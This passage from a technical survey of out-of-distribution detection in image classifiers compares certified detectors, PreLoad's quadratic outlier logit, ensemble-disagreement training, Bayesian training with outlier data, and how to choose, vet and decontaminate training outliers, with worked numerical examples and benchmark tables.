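Meinke and colleagues kept this mixture but replaced the density models with the small detector network they had trained to give guarantees within a box. The detector computes a logit $g(x)$, and the sigmoid of $g(x)$ is the estimated probability that the input is an inlier. Scaling up an input would normally push this logit towards plus or minus infinity, depending on the direction. To rule out plus infinity, the authors force all the weights in the detector's output layer to be negative by writing each as $-e^{h_j}$ and training $h_j$:

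$$g(x) = b - \sum_j e^{h_j}\,r_j(x)$$

The outputs $r_j(x)$ of the last hidden ReLU layer cannot be negative. Far along a ray, each one is constant or grows linearly. If at least one grows, $g$ tends to minus infinity, so the inlier probability tends to zero and the combined prediction becomes uniform. If none grows, the argument gives no guarantee in that direction.

Suppose the only active unit has the value $\alpha$ and an output weight of −0.5, and $b = 4$. At $\alpha = 1$, the inlier probability is 97%. At $\alpha = 20$, it falls to 0.25%, so with ten classes the combined confidence is at most 10.2%.

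The negative weights also mean that $g$ can never exceed $b$, so an input looks most like an inlier when the hidden units are nearly off. Training gives inliers and worst-case outliers equal weight, which tends to make the inlier probability too low. Adding a constant $\Delta$ to $b$ corrects this by multiplying the odds that an input is an inlier by $e^\Delta$. This does not affect the far-away limit, but a larger $\Delta$ weakens the guarantees within a box. $\Delta$ is chosen separately because a trained $\Delta$ would grow until those guarantees disappeared.

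The main drawback is still having to train the second network, but the same detector now has guarantees both near an outlier and far from the training data.

### An extra class with a squared logit

Rashid and colleagues avoid both a second network and averaging over weights. Their method, PreLoad, adds one class for outliers and computes its logit from the squares of the last hidden layer's activations $G_j(x)$:

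$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,G_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The ordinary logits are linear in the activations, while the extra logit is quadratic, so it eventually overtakes all the others if the activations grow along a ray. The logit of an ordinary extra class grows only linearly, so it isn't guaranteed to overtake the others.

The paper proves that in any network with this extra logit, no ordinary class's probability can tend to 100% as an input moves ever farther from the training data. For a ReLU network, under a condition that ensures the activations grow, it also proves that the extra class's probability tends to 100% for almost every input. PreLoad therefore gives far-away inputs a high outlier probability rather than a uniform prediction, which is just as useful for detection. PreLoad flags an input when the extra class has the highest probability, so it needs no separate threshold.

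The theorems do not give the scale at which the extra logit exceeds the ordinary ones. Suppose that at input scale $\alpha$ an ordinary logit is $2\alpha$ and the extra logit is $0.01\alpha^2 - 5$. At a scale of 100, the logits are 200 and 95, so the network still predicts the ordinary class with near certainty. The extra logit becomes larger only at a scale of about 203. Training has to lower this scale by raising the extra logit on collected outliers. One can train the network with the extra class from scratch or fine-tune an existing classifier, and a prediction takes a single forward pass.

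### Bounded inputs such as images

These guarantees concern inputs whose values can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that their scaled noise is no longer an image and describe it as a test for problems with unbounded inputs.

Results on scaled noise also do not reliably predict results on ordinary images. The last-layer Laplace approximation failed completely on scaled noise for MNIST, yet it raised the AUROC on handwritten letters from 89.2% to 92.0%. In the October 2020 experiments, LULA improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection of scaled noise but slightly lowered the classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs, from 67.1% to 66.3%.

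Rashid and colleagues criticize the infinite-feature extension for treating nearby outliers as an afterthought. The criticism is fair for the version that adds units only at the input. The version with units in the hidden layers improved detection on ordinary outlier datasets, but the theorem does not explain that improvement because it covers only the limit far from the training data.

The density model provides some guarantees for images. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images per dataset and computed a region around each in which the model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform level. They checked that these regions contained no training or test images. When they searched the same regions for images that would fool other detectors, Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 failed every time, with an AUROC of 0%. ACET had an AUROC of 99.9% but no guarantee. The density model's guarantee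 does not cover outliers that resemble the inliers, which Meinke and colleagues attribute to Gaussian mixtures being too simple for complex images. With CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the density model had an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for Outlier Exposure.

For images, a guarantee far from the training data mostly protects against faulty input. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a programmer forgets to divide by 255, the network receives every image at 255 times its proper scale, and an ordinary classifier will probably be almost certain of its predictions. A check that rejects pixel values outside the valid range would catch this mistake without any change to the network.

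Such a check is harder to design for measurements with no natural limit, so a guarantee about far-away inputs is useful for them. But the guarantees described here don't give a distance at which confidence becomes low, except for the density model's. Anyone who relies on one should still run the scaling test and record confidence at the scales that could occur in use.

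## Raising output variance with ensembles and Bayesian training

A Laplace approximation samples plausible networks by drawing weights around a single trained network. Another approach is to train several predictors and measure how much their outputs differ. A deep ensemble does this with networks that have the same architecture but start from different random weights. Its members often agree on outliers because ordinary training does not reward disagreement there. Several methods add such a reward, and they differ in how they measure disagreement and which inputs they reward it on.

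### Two heads on shared features

The cheapest version duplicates only the last layer. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, attached two classifier heads to one feature extractor. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities from the two heads and $H$ is the entropy, the discrepancy on an input is

$$d(x) = H(p_1(x)) - H(p_2(x))$$

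Raising $d$ makes one head uncertain and the other certain. Its largest value is $\log K$, which occurs when one head's prediction is uniform and the other's puts all the probability on one class. If both heads are certain but choose different classes, $d$ is zero, so the loss does not reward disagreement about the class itself. The method works as follows:

1. Train the extractor and both heads on labelled inliers with cross-entropy.
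2. Collect unlabelled images that may include both inliers and outliers.
3. Fine-tune for 10 epochs, alternating between two updates. One minimises the cross-entropy of both heads on labelled inliers. The other minimises the same cross-entropy plus $\max\{0,\, m - \bar d\}$, where $\bar d$ is the average discrepancy on a batch of unlabelled images and the margin $m$ is 1.2.
4. Flag an input if $\sum_c |p_{1,c} - p_{2,c}|$ exceeds a threshold. This distance ranges from 0 to 2, and a threshold of 1 worked well.

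The training data does not mark which unlabelled images are outliers. Training on the labelled inliers keeps both heads confident on familiar images, so the easiest way to raise the average discrepancy is to raise it on unfamiliar ones.

The loss stops rewarding discrepancy once the average reaches the margin, which causes trouble when outliers are rare. Yu and Aizawa varied the number of outliers mixed with 9,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images. Detection error here is the average of the two error rates at the best threshold:

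| Outliers in the mixture | Average $d$ on inliers | Average $d$ on outliers | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.05 | 3.08 | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 4.03 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 3.93 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 1.08 | 3.40 | 3.8% |

With 100 classes, $d$ cannot exceed 4.6. If 500 outliers all reached that value and the inliers stayed at zero, the average would be only 0.24. Training can therefore reach 1.2 only by making the heads differ on inliers too, and the weighted average in the bottom row is 1.20. The margin should be below $\log K$ times the expected share of outliers, so that training can reach it without making the heads differ on inliers.

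In the main results, a CIFAR-100 classifier set to accept 95% of inliers also accepted 1.9% of resized TinyImageNet photographs, compared with 43.1% for ODIN and 20.6% for an ensemble of five classifiers. The 1.9% was the method's worst result across 20 combinations of network, inliers and outliers.

However, the unlabelled images were the test images. Yu and Aizawa also tuned the method on 1,000 images from each dataset, labelled as inliers or outliers. The results therefore show how well the method sorts a batch it has already trained on, which is easier than detecting new kinds of outlier. In a smaller test, they trained on cropped TinyImageNet photographs and tested on cropped scenes from LSUN, with a detection error of 0.5%, but the two collections are fairly similar.

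Fine-tuning also lowered classification accuracy by 5%. Yu and Aizawa suggest keeping the original classifier for predictions and using the two heads only for detection.

### Giving each network a different false label

Outliers from new classes of the same kind of image are harder to detect. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) also uses an unlabelled mixture, but fine-tunes separate copies of a trained classifier. Each copy trains on the labelled inliers and the whole mixture, with every unlabelled image given the same arbitrary label. That label might be "bird" for one copy and "car" for another.

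Suppose the mixture contains a deer, which is a familiar class, and a frog, which is not. The labelled data include many correctly labelled deer, so the network has to learn an exception before it calls this deer a bird. The labelled data include no frogs, so the network learns the frog's false label sooner. Training stops when accuracy on held-out inliers begins to fall. By then the copies usually agree on deer but give frogs different labels. Without early stopping, they would also learn the false labels for inliers and disagree about those. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters with few false labels in each.

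For three datasets, they treated half of the classes as inliers and the other half as outliers. They fine-tuned three small networks on the mixture, half of which consisted of outliers, and tested them on separate images from the same classes. The table shows AUROC:

| Dataset split in half | Ordinary ensemble | Outlier Exposure | Two heads | Different false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
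| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 82% | 69% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 74% | 70% | 81% |

The two-headed network did worse than an ordinary ensemble on all three, even though it was tuned with test outliers. Outlier Exposure was at a disadvantage because it trained on unrelated web photographs, while the new method trained on examples of the new classes. The results are best read as evidence of how much unlabelled examples of a new class can help.

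The detection score also matters. Țifrea and colleagues average the distance between the predictions of every pair of networks, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. Like output variance, this distance is large when the networks confidently predict different classes and zero when they all make the same uncertain prediction. It can therefore distinguish outliers from ambiguous inliers in cases where the entropy of the averaged prediction cannot. Over six pairs of datasets, their ensembles reached an average AUROC of 94% with this distance and 77% with entropy. For ordinary ensembles, whose members are more alike, entropy was slightly better, at 87% against 86%.

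### Rewarding variance on random inputs

Without any unlabelled outliers, one can reward disagreement on random inputs. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, did this for regression, where each of $M$ networks predicts a number $\mu_m(x)$. Their loss is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[\ell_m(x,y)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

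Here $\ell_m$ is the ordinary loss of network $m$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction, and the random inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range. The derivative of the variance with respect to one prediction is $2(\mu_m - \bar\mu)/M$. Training therefore pushes each prediction away from the average, and pushes hardest on those already farthest from it. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest $\gamma$ that does not worsen predictions on held-out inliers.

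They justify the uniform distribution with a worst-case argument. If there are $N$ possible inputs, the uniform distribution gives each a probability of $1/N$, and any other distribution gives some input less. The uniform distribution therefore minimizes the worst-case Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unknown distribution of test outliers. But almost every image drawn uniformly is noise, so these images are not a good sample of likely outliers.

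One experiment predicted people's ages from photographs. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on 2,000 images of men and used the oldest 10% of people as outliers. They also tried rewarding variance on the training inputs instead of random ones. The table gives the negative log probability of the true ages, averaged over 20 runs, so lower is better:

| Training | Outliers | Inliers |
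|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 1.31 | −0.219 |
| Variance rewarded on training inputs | 1.26 | −0.230 |
| Variance rewarded on random inputs | 1.13 | −0.231 |

Random inputs gave the better result on outliers without worsening the result on inliers. It is less clear why noise should improve predictions for older faces. Standard deviations between runs were about 0.2, though the paper reports a statistically significant improvement over the other methods. The measure improves with more accurate predictions as well as with wider uncertainty, so it does not show how well the variance detects outliers.

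In a second comparison, the networks predicted how strongly 38 proteins bind to short DNA sequences. Rewarding variance on random inputs worked better than rewarding it on training inputs for 26 proteins when the outliers were the strongest-binding 10% of sequences, but for only 21, just over half, when the outliers were sequences rich in the bases G and C.

High variance also has causes other than unfamiliar inputs. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which applies ensembles to reinforcement learning, notes that variance alone cannot distinguish random noise from a change in distribution. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, treats disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty rather than a complete measure of abnormality.

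### Why disagreement on inliers can do harm

Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing on training inputs is an old technique that works well for small models but often fails for large classifiers. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets and either rewarded or penalised disagreement on the training data. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it worsened 61% of 134 ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks were 71.5% accurate with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one.

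The explanation starts with an identity. If $f_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average prediction, then

$$\ell(\bar f, y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(f_i,y) - \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(f_i,y) - \ell(\bar f,y)\Big]$$

The bracketed term measures diversity. It is never negative for cross-entropy, so more diversity lowers the ensemble's loss as long as its members' average loss doesn't rise as much.

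When a prediction is confident and correct, added disagreement raises the members' average loss by more than it raises diversity. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's loss is 0.01. If one of them drops to 0.59, diversity rises from 0 to 0.03, but the members' average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.27, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.24. Large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions on inliers, so most of the added disagreement affects predictions that it can only make worse. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified many of the test images on which disagreement grew.

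An outlier has no correct class, so disagreement between ensemble members cannot reduce accuracy on it, and the training is meant to lower confidence there through disagreement. The results of Abe and colleagues are therefore evidence against rewarding disagreement on inliers, but not against rewarding it only on outliers. They also found that 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks performed similarly or better with a penalty on inlier disagreement, which suggests that minimising variance on inliers is usually safe for such networks.

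Regression is different because one ensemble member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large regression ensembles can benefit from diversity. This fits the age experiment, in which rewarding variance on training inputs did no harm.

Rewarding disagreement only on outliers still carries some risk when outliers resemble inliers or the training data mix the two. A network's outputs on similar images are linked, so pushing predictions apart on an outlier can also push them apart on an inlier. Examples are the accuracy that Yu and Aizawa lost in fine-tuning and the need for early stopping with false labels.

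### Treating outliers as data in Bayesian training

LULA uses outliers to adjust an approximate posterior after training. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead put the outliers into the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that describes the observed labels. They suspected that Bayesian networks detected outliers worse than Outlier Exposure simply because they had not trained on any. They tried four ways of labelling the outliers:

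- **None class:** the network gets an extra class, and every training outlier belongs to it.
- **Soft labels:** every label is a vector of probabilities, and an outlier's label is the uniform vector. The likelihood is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random probability vectors.
- **Mixed labels:** inliers keep ordinary labels with the usual likelihood, while outliers have uniform labels with the Dirichlet likelihood.
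- **Outlier Exposure likelihood:** each outlier appears in the data $K$ times, once with each class label.

The table shows FPR95 averaged over six outlier datasets. The training outliers were downscaled ImageNet photographs, and the Laplace approximation was a simple diagonal one over all layers:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| Laplace | 53.6% | 81.3% |
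| Deep ensemble | 32.3% | 73.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 22.8% | 54.0% |
| Laplace, Outlier Exposure likelihood | 23.3% | 53.9% |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 21.8% | 52.5% |
| Laplace, soft labels | 38.5% | 60.9% |
| Laplace, none class | 20.1% | 47.4% |
| Deep ensemble, none class | 17.0% | 44.4% |

Training on outliers more than halved FPR95 for the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 in three of the four versions. Soft labels worked badly there because the Dirichlet likelihood takes the logarithm of each label probability, which is undefined for the zeros in an ordinary class label. They also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.6% to 72.3%. The none class lowered accuracy less, from 94.8% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.6% to 76.2% on CIFAR-100.

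These results support the suspicion about outliers more than they support Bayesian averaging. With the Outlier Exposure loss, adding a Laplace approximation changed FPR95 by half a point or less on these two datasets. The none class did better, but the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary network with a none class, so the advantage may come from the extra class alone.

Averaging did improve calibration. Adding the Laplace approximation to Outlier Exposure lowered expected calibration error from 13.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.0% to 4.4% on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the version with a none class was less well calibrated than the other three. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that corrupted inliers look partly like outliers, so the none class receives some of the probability that should go to the correct class.

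### Whether the result is still a posterior

Adding a none class for outliers gives the model $K+1$ classes. The outliers are then labelled observations, and Bayes' rule applies as usual. But the posterior depends on how many outliers someone chose to add. Doubling their number has the same effect as observing twice as many inputs from the none class.

The Outlier Exposure likelihood is harder to defend. In a ten-class problem, it counts each outlier ten times, once with each label, although nobody observed ten different labels for the same photograph. Recovering the original weight of the Outlier Exposure term requires multiplying the log-likelihood of the outliers by a small constant. This step, known as tempering, produces a distribution that differs from the one Bayes' rule gives for those data. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that this version relies on a heuristic. Mixed labels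 fall in between in this respect, since they assume separate processes for labelling inliers and outliers.

Adding outliers to the likelihood can also lower the output variance on them. In the earlier two-class example, an extra unit with a value of 10 on an outlier and 0 on the training data added a variance of 100. Adding that outlier to the training data with a uniform prediction contributes a curvature of $0.25 \times 10^2 = 25$, which reduces the added variance to $100/26 \approx 3.8$. The network is still uncertain about the outlier, but mainly because its average prediction is uniform or favours the none class, whereas with LULA the uncertainty comes from the added variance.

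### Choosing between these methods and LULA

| Method | Networks to train | Existing predictions | Additional data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LULA | None, only added units | Nearly unchanged | Collected outliers or noise |
| Two heads | One, fine-tuned | Change unless one keeps the original classifier | Unlabelled mixture |
| Different false labels | At least two, fine-tuned | Change unless one keeps the original classifier | Unlabelled mixture |
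| Variance on random inputs | Several (four in the experiments) | Change | None |
| Laplace with a none class | One, trained with outliers | Change | Collected outliers |

The false-label method is attractive when unlabelled data from actual use are available and the same kind of outlier recurs. Țifrea and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks each week's X-rays for a new disease. On a set of medical benchmarks, their method averaged an AUROC of 91%, compared with 85% for the best competitor. In their experiments on ordinary images, fine-tuning took about five minutes on two graphics processors. The networks have to train on a batch that contains outliers, so the method is unsuitable when each input needs an immediate answer or when outliers are isolated cases.

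More networks usually help, but with diminishing returns. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) compares methods that predict a set of plausible class probabilities instead of a single list. Its single-network method scored 0.885 at detecting house numbers, where 1 is perfect, while the best ensemble method scored 0.943 with five networks and 0.953 with ten. Extra heads take less computation than extra networks but may add little. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), a study of aerial and satellite images, FPR95 ranged only from 36.9% to 40.5% across two to seven heads and five strengths of the disagreement reward, with standard deviations of 3 to 6 points between runs.

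LULA is most useful when a trained classifier's predictions must not change and no unlabelled data from deployment are available. If retraining is possible, the none class is the stronger option. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 47.4%, compared with 68.4% for LULA with a tuned prior variance, although the two experiments used different Laplace approximations. Adding a none class to each member of a deep ensemble lowered FPR95 further on both CIFAR datasets, but this requires training several networks.

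## Choosing the outliers to train on

Nearly all the methods described so far need training outliers, and most accept any kind. These can be noise images, realistic generated images, a large collection of photographs, or difficult examples chosen for being close to the training data. Noise is the easiest to produce, but it helps little when the outliers that appear in use are photographs.

### Photographs compared with GAN images

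A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In 2018 Lee and colleagues trained a classifier together with a GAN that made images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learned to have low confidence on them. Hendrycks and colleagues ran this method and then fine-tuned the resulting network on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images:

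| Classifier and measure | Ordinary training | With GAN images | After fine-tuning on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

Photographs made a much larger difference than GAN images, which had little effect. The network in the last column was trained on both, so the table does not show the effect of photographs alone. However, a similar CIFAR-10 network reached 9.5% after fine-tuning on photographs without any GAN images, so the GAN stage probably contributed little.

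The conditions of the comparison were less favorable to the GAN than those of the original experiments. Lee and colleagues had tuned a new network for each kind of test outlier, while Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings. GANs of that type also could not reliably generate larger images or text. The result is strong evidence against the GANs of 2018 but provides little evidence about newer image generators.

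### Size and variety

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of variety with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. In the earlier example with five inliers and four outliers, raising the threshold catches the four outliers one by one, at precisions of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, so the AUPR is their average, 83%.

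Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. If the example had ten copies of every inlier, the AUROC would still be 80%, but the AUPR would fall to 59%. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of outliers, which was 17% in these experiments.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 59.2%, and the one fine-tuned on 80 Million Tiny Images had 90.5%. A classifier that trained on ten classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers had 78.5%, so ten classes gave about 60% of that improvement. With 30 classes the average was 85.1% and with 50 it was 85.3%, and further classes barely helped.

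Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that variety matters, not just the number of images. These results alone do not separate the two. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so going from ten classes to 50 also raised the total from 5,000 to 25,000 images, unless they kept it fixed.

Two other results are better evidence that variety matters. Limiting the outliers to 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images hardly affected detection. But using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection over ordinary training. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but they come from only ten classes. A few tens of thousands of varied photographs are therefore a reasonable target for classifiers of this kind.

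### Closeness to the inliers

Training outliers do not have to resemble the outliers that the network encounters in use. Training on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers raised the AUPR of an MNIST digit classifier from 94.2% to 97.0%. For film reviews, replacing sentences from Wikipedia with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, changed the AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

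Similarity to the inliers matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues found that text outliers worked significantly better when processed to be more like the inliers. For a model that predicts text one character at a time, they converted Wikipedia to lower case and removed every character that never occurs in the inlier text. Without this step, the network can recognize an outlier from one capital letter and lower its loss without learning anything about the language.

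Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network improved detection of the most difficult test outliers but slightly weakened detection of noise. A training set made up only of hard examples therefore leaves the network less able to detect some other kinds of outlier.

### Training on a few outlier images

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) studies anomaly detection, in which the inliers have no class labels. In its main test, all the inliers come from one class, such as airplanes, and the test outliers come from the dataset's other classes. An ordinary two-class network learns to separate the inliers from random photographs of other things.

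On 30 ImageNet classes, this network had an average AUROC of 97.7% with the full outlier collection, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat that method. More varied outliers also helped, but a network trained only to tell cars from beavers was already competitive at detecting things other than cars.

Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the outliers to a single image. The best one gave an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. They found it with an evolutionary search that selected images by their AUROC on the test set, so the figure is an upper estimate that a user could not expect to match. Performance depends heavily on the choice of image. With the worst image they found, the two-class network had an AUROC of 26.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

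The 79.3% came from a different classifier, which maps each input to a vector $z$ and sets the probability that it is an inlier to $e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2}$. This probability is 100% at the origin and about 2% at a distance of 2. Training pulls all inliers towards the origin, so the network learns a compact region for them even without outliers. This helped when there were very few outliers, but the two-class network overtook this classifier at about eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

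These results conflict less with those of Hendrycks and colleagues than they seem to, because the two papers set different standards. Liznerski and colleagues asked how many outliers it takes to beat methods that mostly used none. Hendrycks and colleagues asked how far they could shrink a large collection without losing performance. A few outliers can be enough to beat those methods even if matching the full collection's performance takes many more. The results with ten CIFAR-100 classes also show that a relatively small set of outliers provides much of the benefit.

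A single class occupies a small part of the space of images, so a few outliers can mark its limits. Liznerski and colleagues needed more outliers for strong performance when they reversed their test, treating one class as outliers and all the others as inliers. The inliers in the reversed test are closer to those of a classifier with ten or a hundred classes.

In those experiments, the test outliers were photographs of objects, like the training outliers. Training on random photographs, however many, helped little with detecting small defects in photographs of manufactured parts. Random photographs don't show how a part can be damaged. The two networks had AUROCs of about 66% and 70%, while a specialised method reached about 99%.

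Suitable outliers may be scarce. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of industrial sound recordings, which are plentiful for working machines but rare for faulty ones. A few recordings of real faults are likely to be more useful than thousands of unrelated recordings. With so few outliers, the compact classifier is a safer choice than the two-class one.

### Inlier classes among the outliers

A large collection from the web probably contains pictures of the training classes. Suppose dogs make up a tenth of the inliers, and a share $c$ of the training outliers are dogs of the same kind. By the formula for the optimal output of Outlier Exposure, the weight on the true class probabilities for a dog is $w = 1/(1 + 10\lambda c)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a true probability of 0.95, this gives:

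| Share of outliers that are dogs | $w$ | Optimal confidence on a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A little contamination does little harm if it is spread over all the classes, but can badly affect one class if concentrated there. "Dog" remains the most probable class in every row, so the problem can't be detected from accuracy.

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an extreme case. Its method takes the internal features of training images, pushes them across a decision boundary and turns them into pictures with an image generator. Without the push, the "outliers" were just new pictures of the training classes. The resulting CIFAR-100 detector had an AUROC of 7.8%, so it nearly always ranked real outliers as more familiar than inliers. Its classification accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 77.6% for the full method.

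To check for contamination, one can compare the average confidence on each class of held-out inliers before and after training with outliers. A sharp drop in one or two classes suggests that the outliers contain examples of those classes. One can also run an ordinary classifier over the outlier collection and look at the images on which it is most confident. Deleting all of these automatically would also remove real outliers that the classifier gets wrong, which are the most useful ones to train on.

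Training on outliers from an unlabelled mixture requires separating out the inliers first. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two earlier methods, UDG and ETOOD, that cluster similar images and use the clusters to pick out probable inliers.

### Overlap between training and test outliers

If the same outliers appear in training and testing, the test measures whether the network remembers them. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images because CIFAR-100 was one of the outlier test sets for the CIFAR-10 classifier. For larger images, they took outliers from ImageNet-22K after removing the thousand classes in the standard ImageNet set.

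Training and test outliers can still be related after shared images or classes are removed. Training a Tiny ImageNet classifier with outliers from thousands of ImageNet classes lowered its FPR95 on 800 other ImageNet classes from 67.3% to 11.6%. Both sets of photographs came from the same parent collection, so this result is weaker evidence about outliers from new sources than the results on house numbers or icons.

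When the training outliers overlap with a test set, detection is much better on that set than on others of similar difficulty. Comparing class lists finds shared classes, and comparing images by their internal features finds near duplicates. The most convincing check is to train again without the suspected classes and see whether the advantage disappears.

Test outliers can also overlap with the inliers. When testing their house-number classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues removed number icons from a set of icons, and letters such as "O" and "l" from a set of characters. Otherwise, the classifier would have been marked wrong for confidently reading these images as digits, which is a reasonable answer.

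Overlap with the test classes is harder to see when a network is pretrained. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to compare each image with the phrases "a photo of a" followed by the inlier class and "a photo of something". Without further training, CLIP had an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% for the two-class network trained with outliers. But CLIP may well have seen the test classes during pretraining, and Liznerski and colleagues warn that such results might not carry over to other data. On MNIST digits, its AUROC was only 59.0%.

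### Resolution, compression and other accidental cues

Inliers and outliers from different sources usually differ in more than their content. One set may contain enlarged small pictures, or images saved with JPEG compression, which leaves faint square blocks. If such a difference separates the two sets perfectly, the network can minimise its loss by detecting it and ignoring the objects in the pictures. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes this as overfitting to the shift between datasets and warns that it makes detection of unknown classes unreliable.

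The failure is easy to miss because training appears to go very well. For a ten-class network, the outlier term quickly approaches its minimum of 2.30, but the network gets no better at detecting outliers from another source. This happened when Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted training images as outliers and their classifier memorised them.

A direct check is to process some held-out inliers like the outliers, for example by shrinking and enlarging them or saving them with the outlier collection's JPEG settings, and then measure confidence again. If confidence drops sharply, but does not for an ordinarily trained network, the network trained on outliers has learned to detect the processing. Another check is to train a small network to tell the two sets apart using patches too small to show an object. If it is almost always right, the sets differ in some low-level way. The remedy is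 to process both sets the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in testing when they cropped ImageNet photographs around the main object, as in Tiny ImageNet.

Resolution also matters for generated images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used *GOOD* (unrelated to the certified training method of the same name) to generate outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier that takes 32-by-32-pixel images. A generator of 128-pixel images gave an average FPR95 of 19.5%, compared with 25.7% for a generator of 512-pixel images. The researchers suggest that the 128-pixel generator lost less information in resizing and was better suited to low-resolution images. The 512-pixel generator did better on a test set of textures, at 23.5% against 29.8%. The generators were different models, so resizing may not explain the whole difference.

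### Replacements for 80 Million Tiny Images

Much of the evidence on outlier choice relies on 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators withdrew in 2020. Liznerski and colleagues note that it contains offensive labels and say they used it only so that others could compare results.

Later experiments mostly use low-resolution ImageNet photographs. Kristiadi and colleagues used such images for LULA in 2021, and the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used a set called TIN-597. This change makes older and newer results hard to compare. It also makes the training outliers more likely to overlap with the test sets, because Tiny ImageNet, a common test set, is part of ImageNet. Anyone who trains on ImageNet photographs has to remove the classes that appear in the test sets.

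### Virtual outliers in feature space

Some methods create outliers among the network's internal features, just before the last layer, instead of collecting outlier images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), from 2022, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples points from its tails. Training then gives these points a higher energy than the inliers. The method needs no image generator because it samples features directly.

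Liao and colleagues compare VOS with later methods. NPOS also creates features but does not assume that they are Gaussian, while DreamOOD and BOOD create whole images. The table gives the average share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of inliers. ImageNet-100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by energy | 80.2% | 48.7% |
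| VOS | 74.0% | 49.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| DreamOOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |

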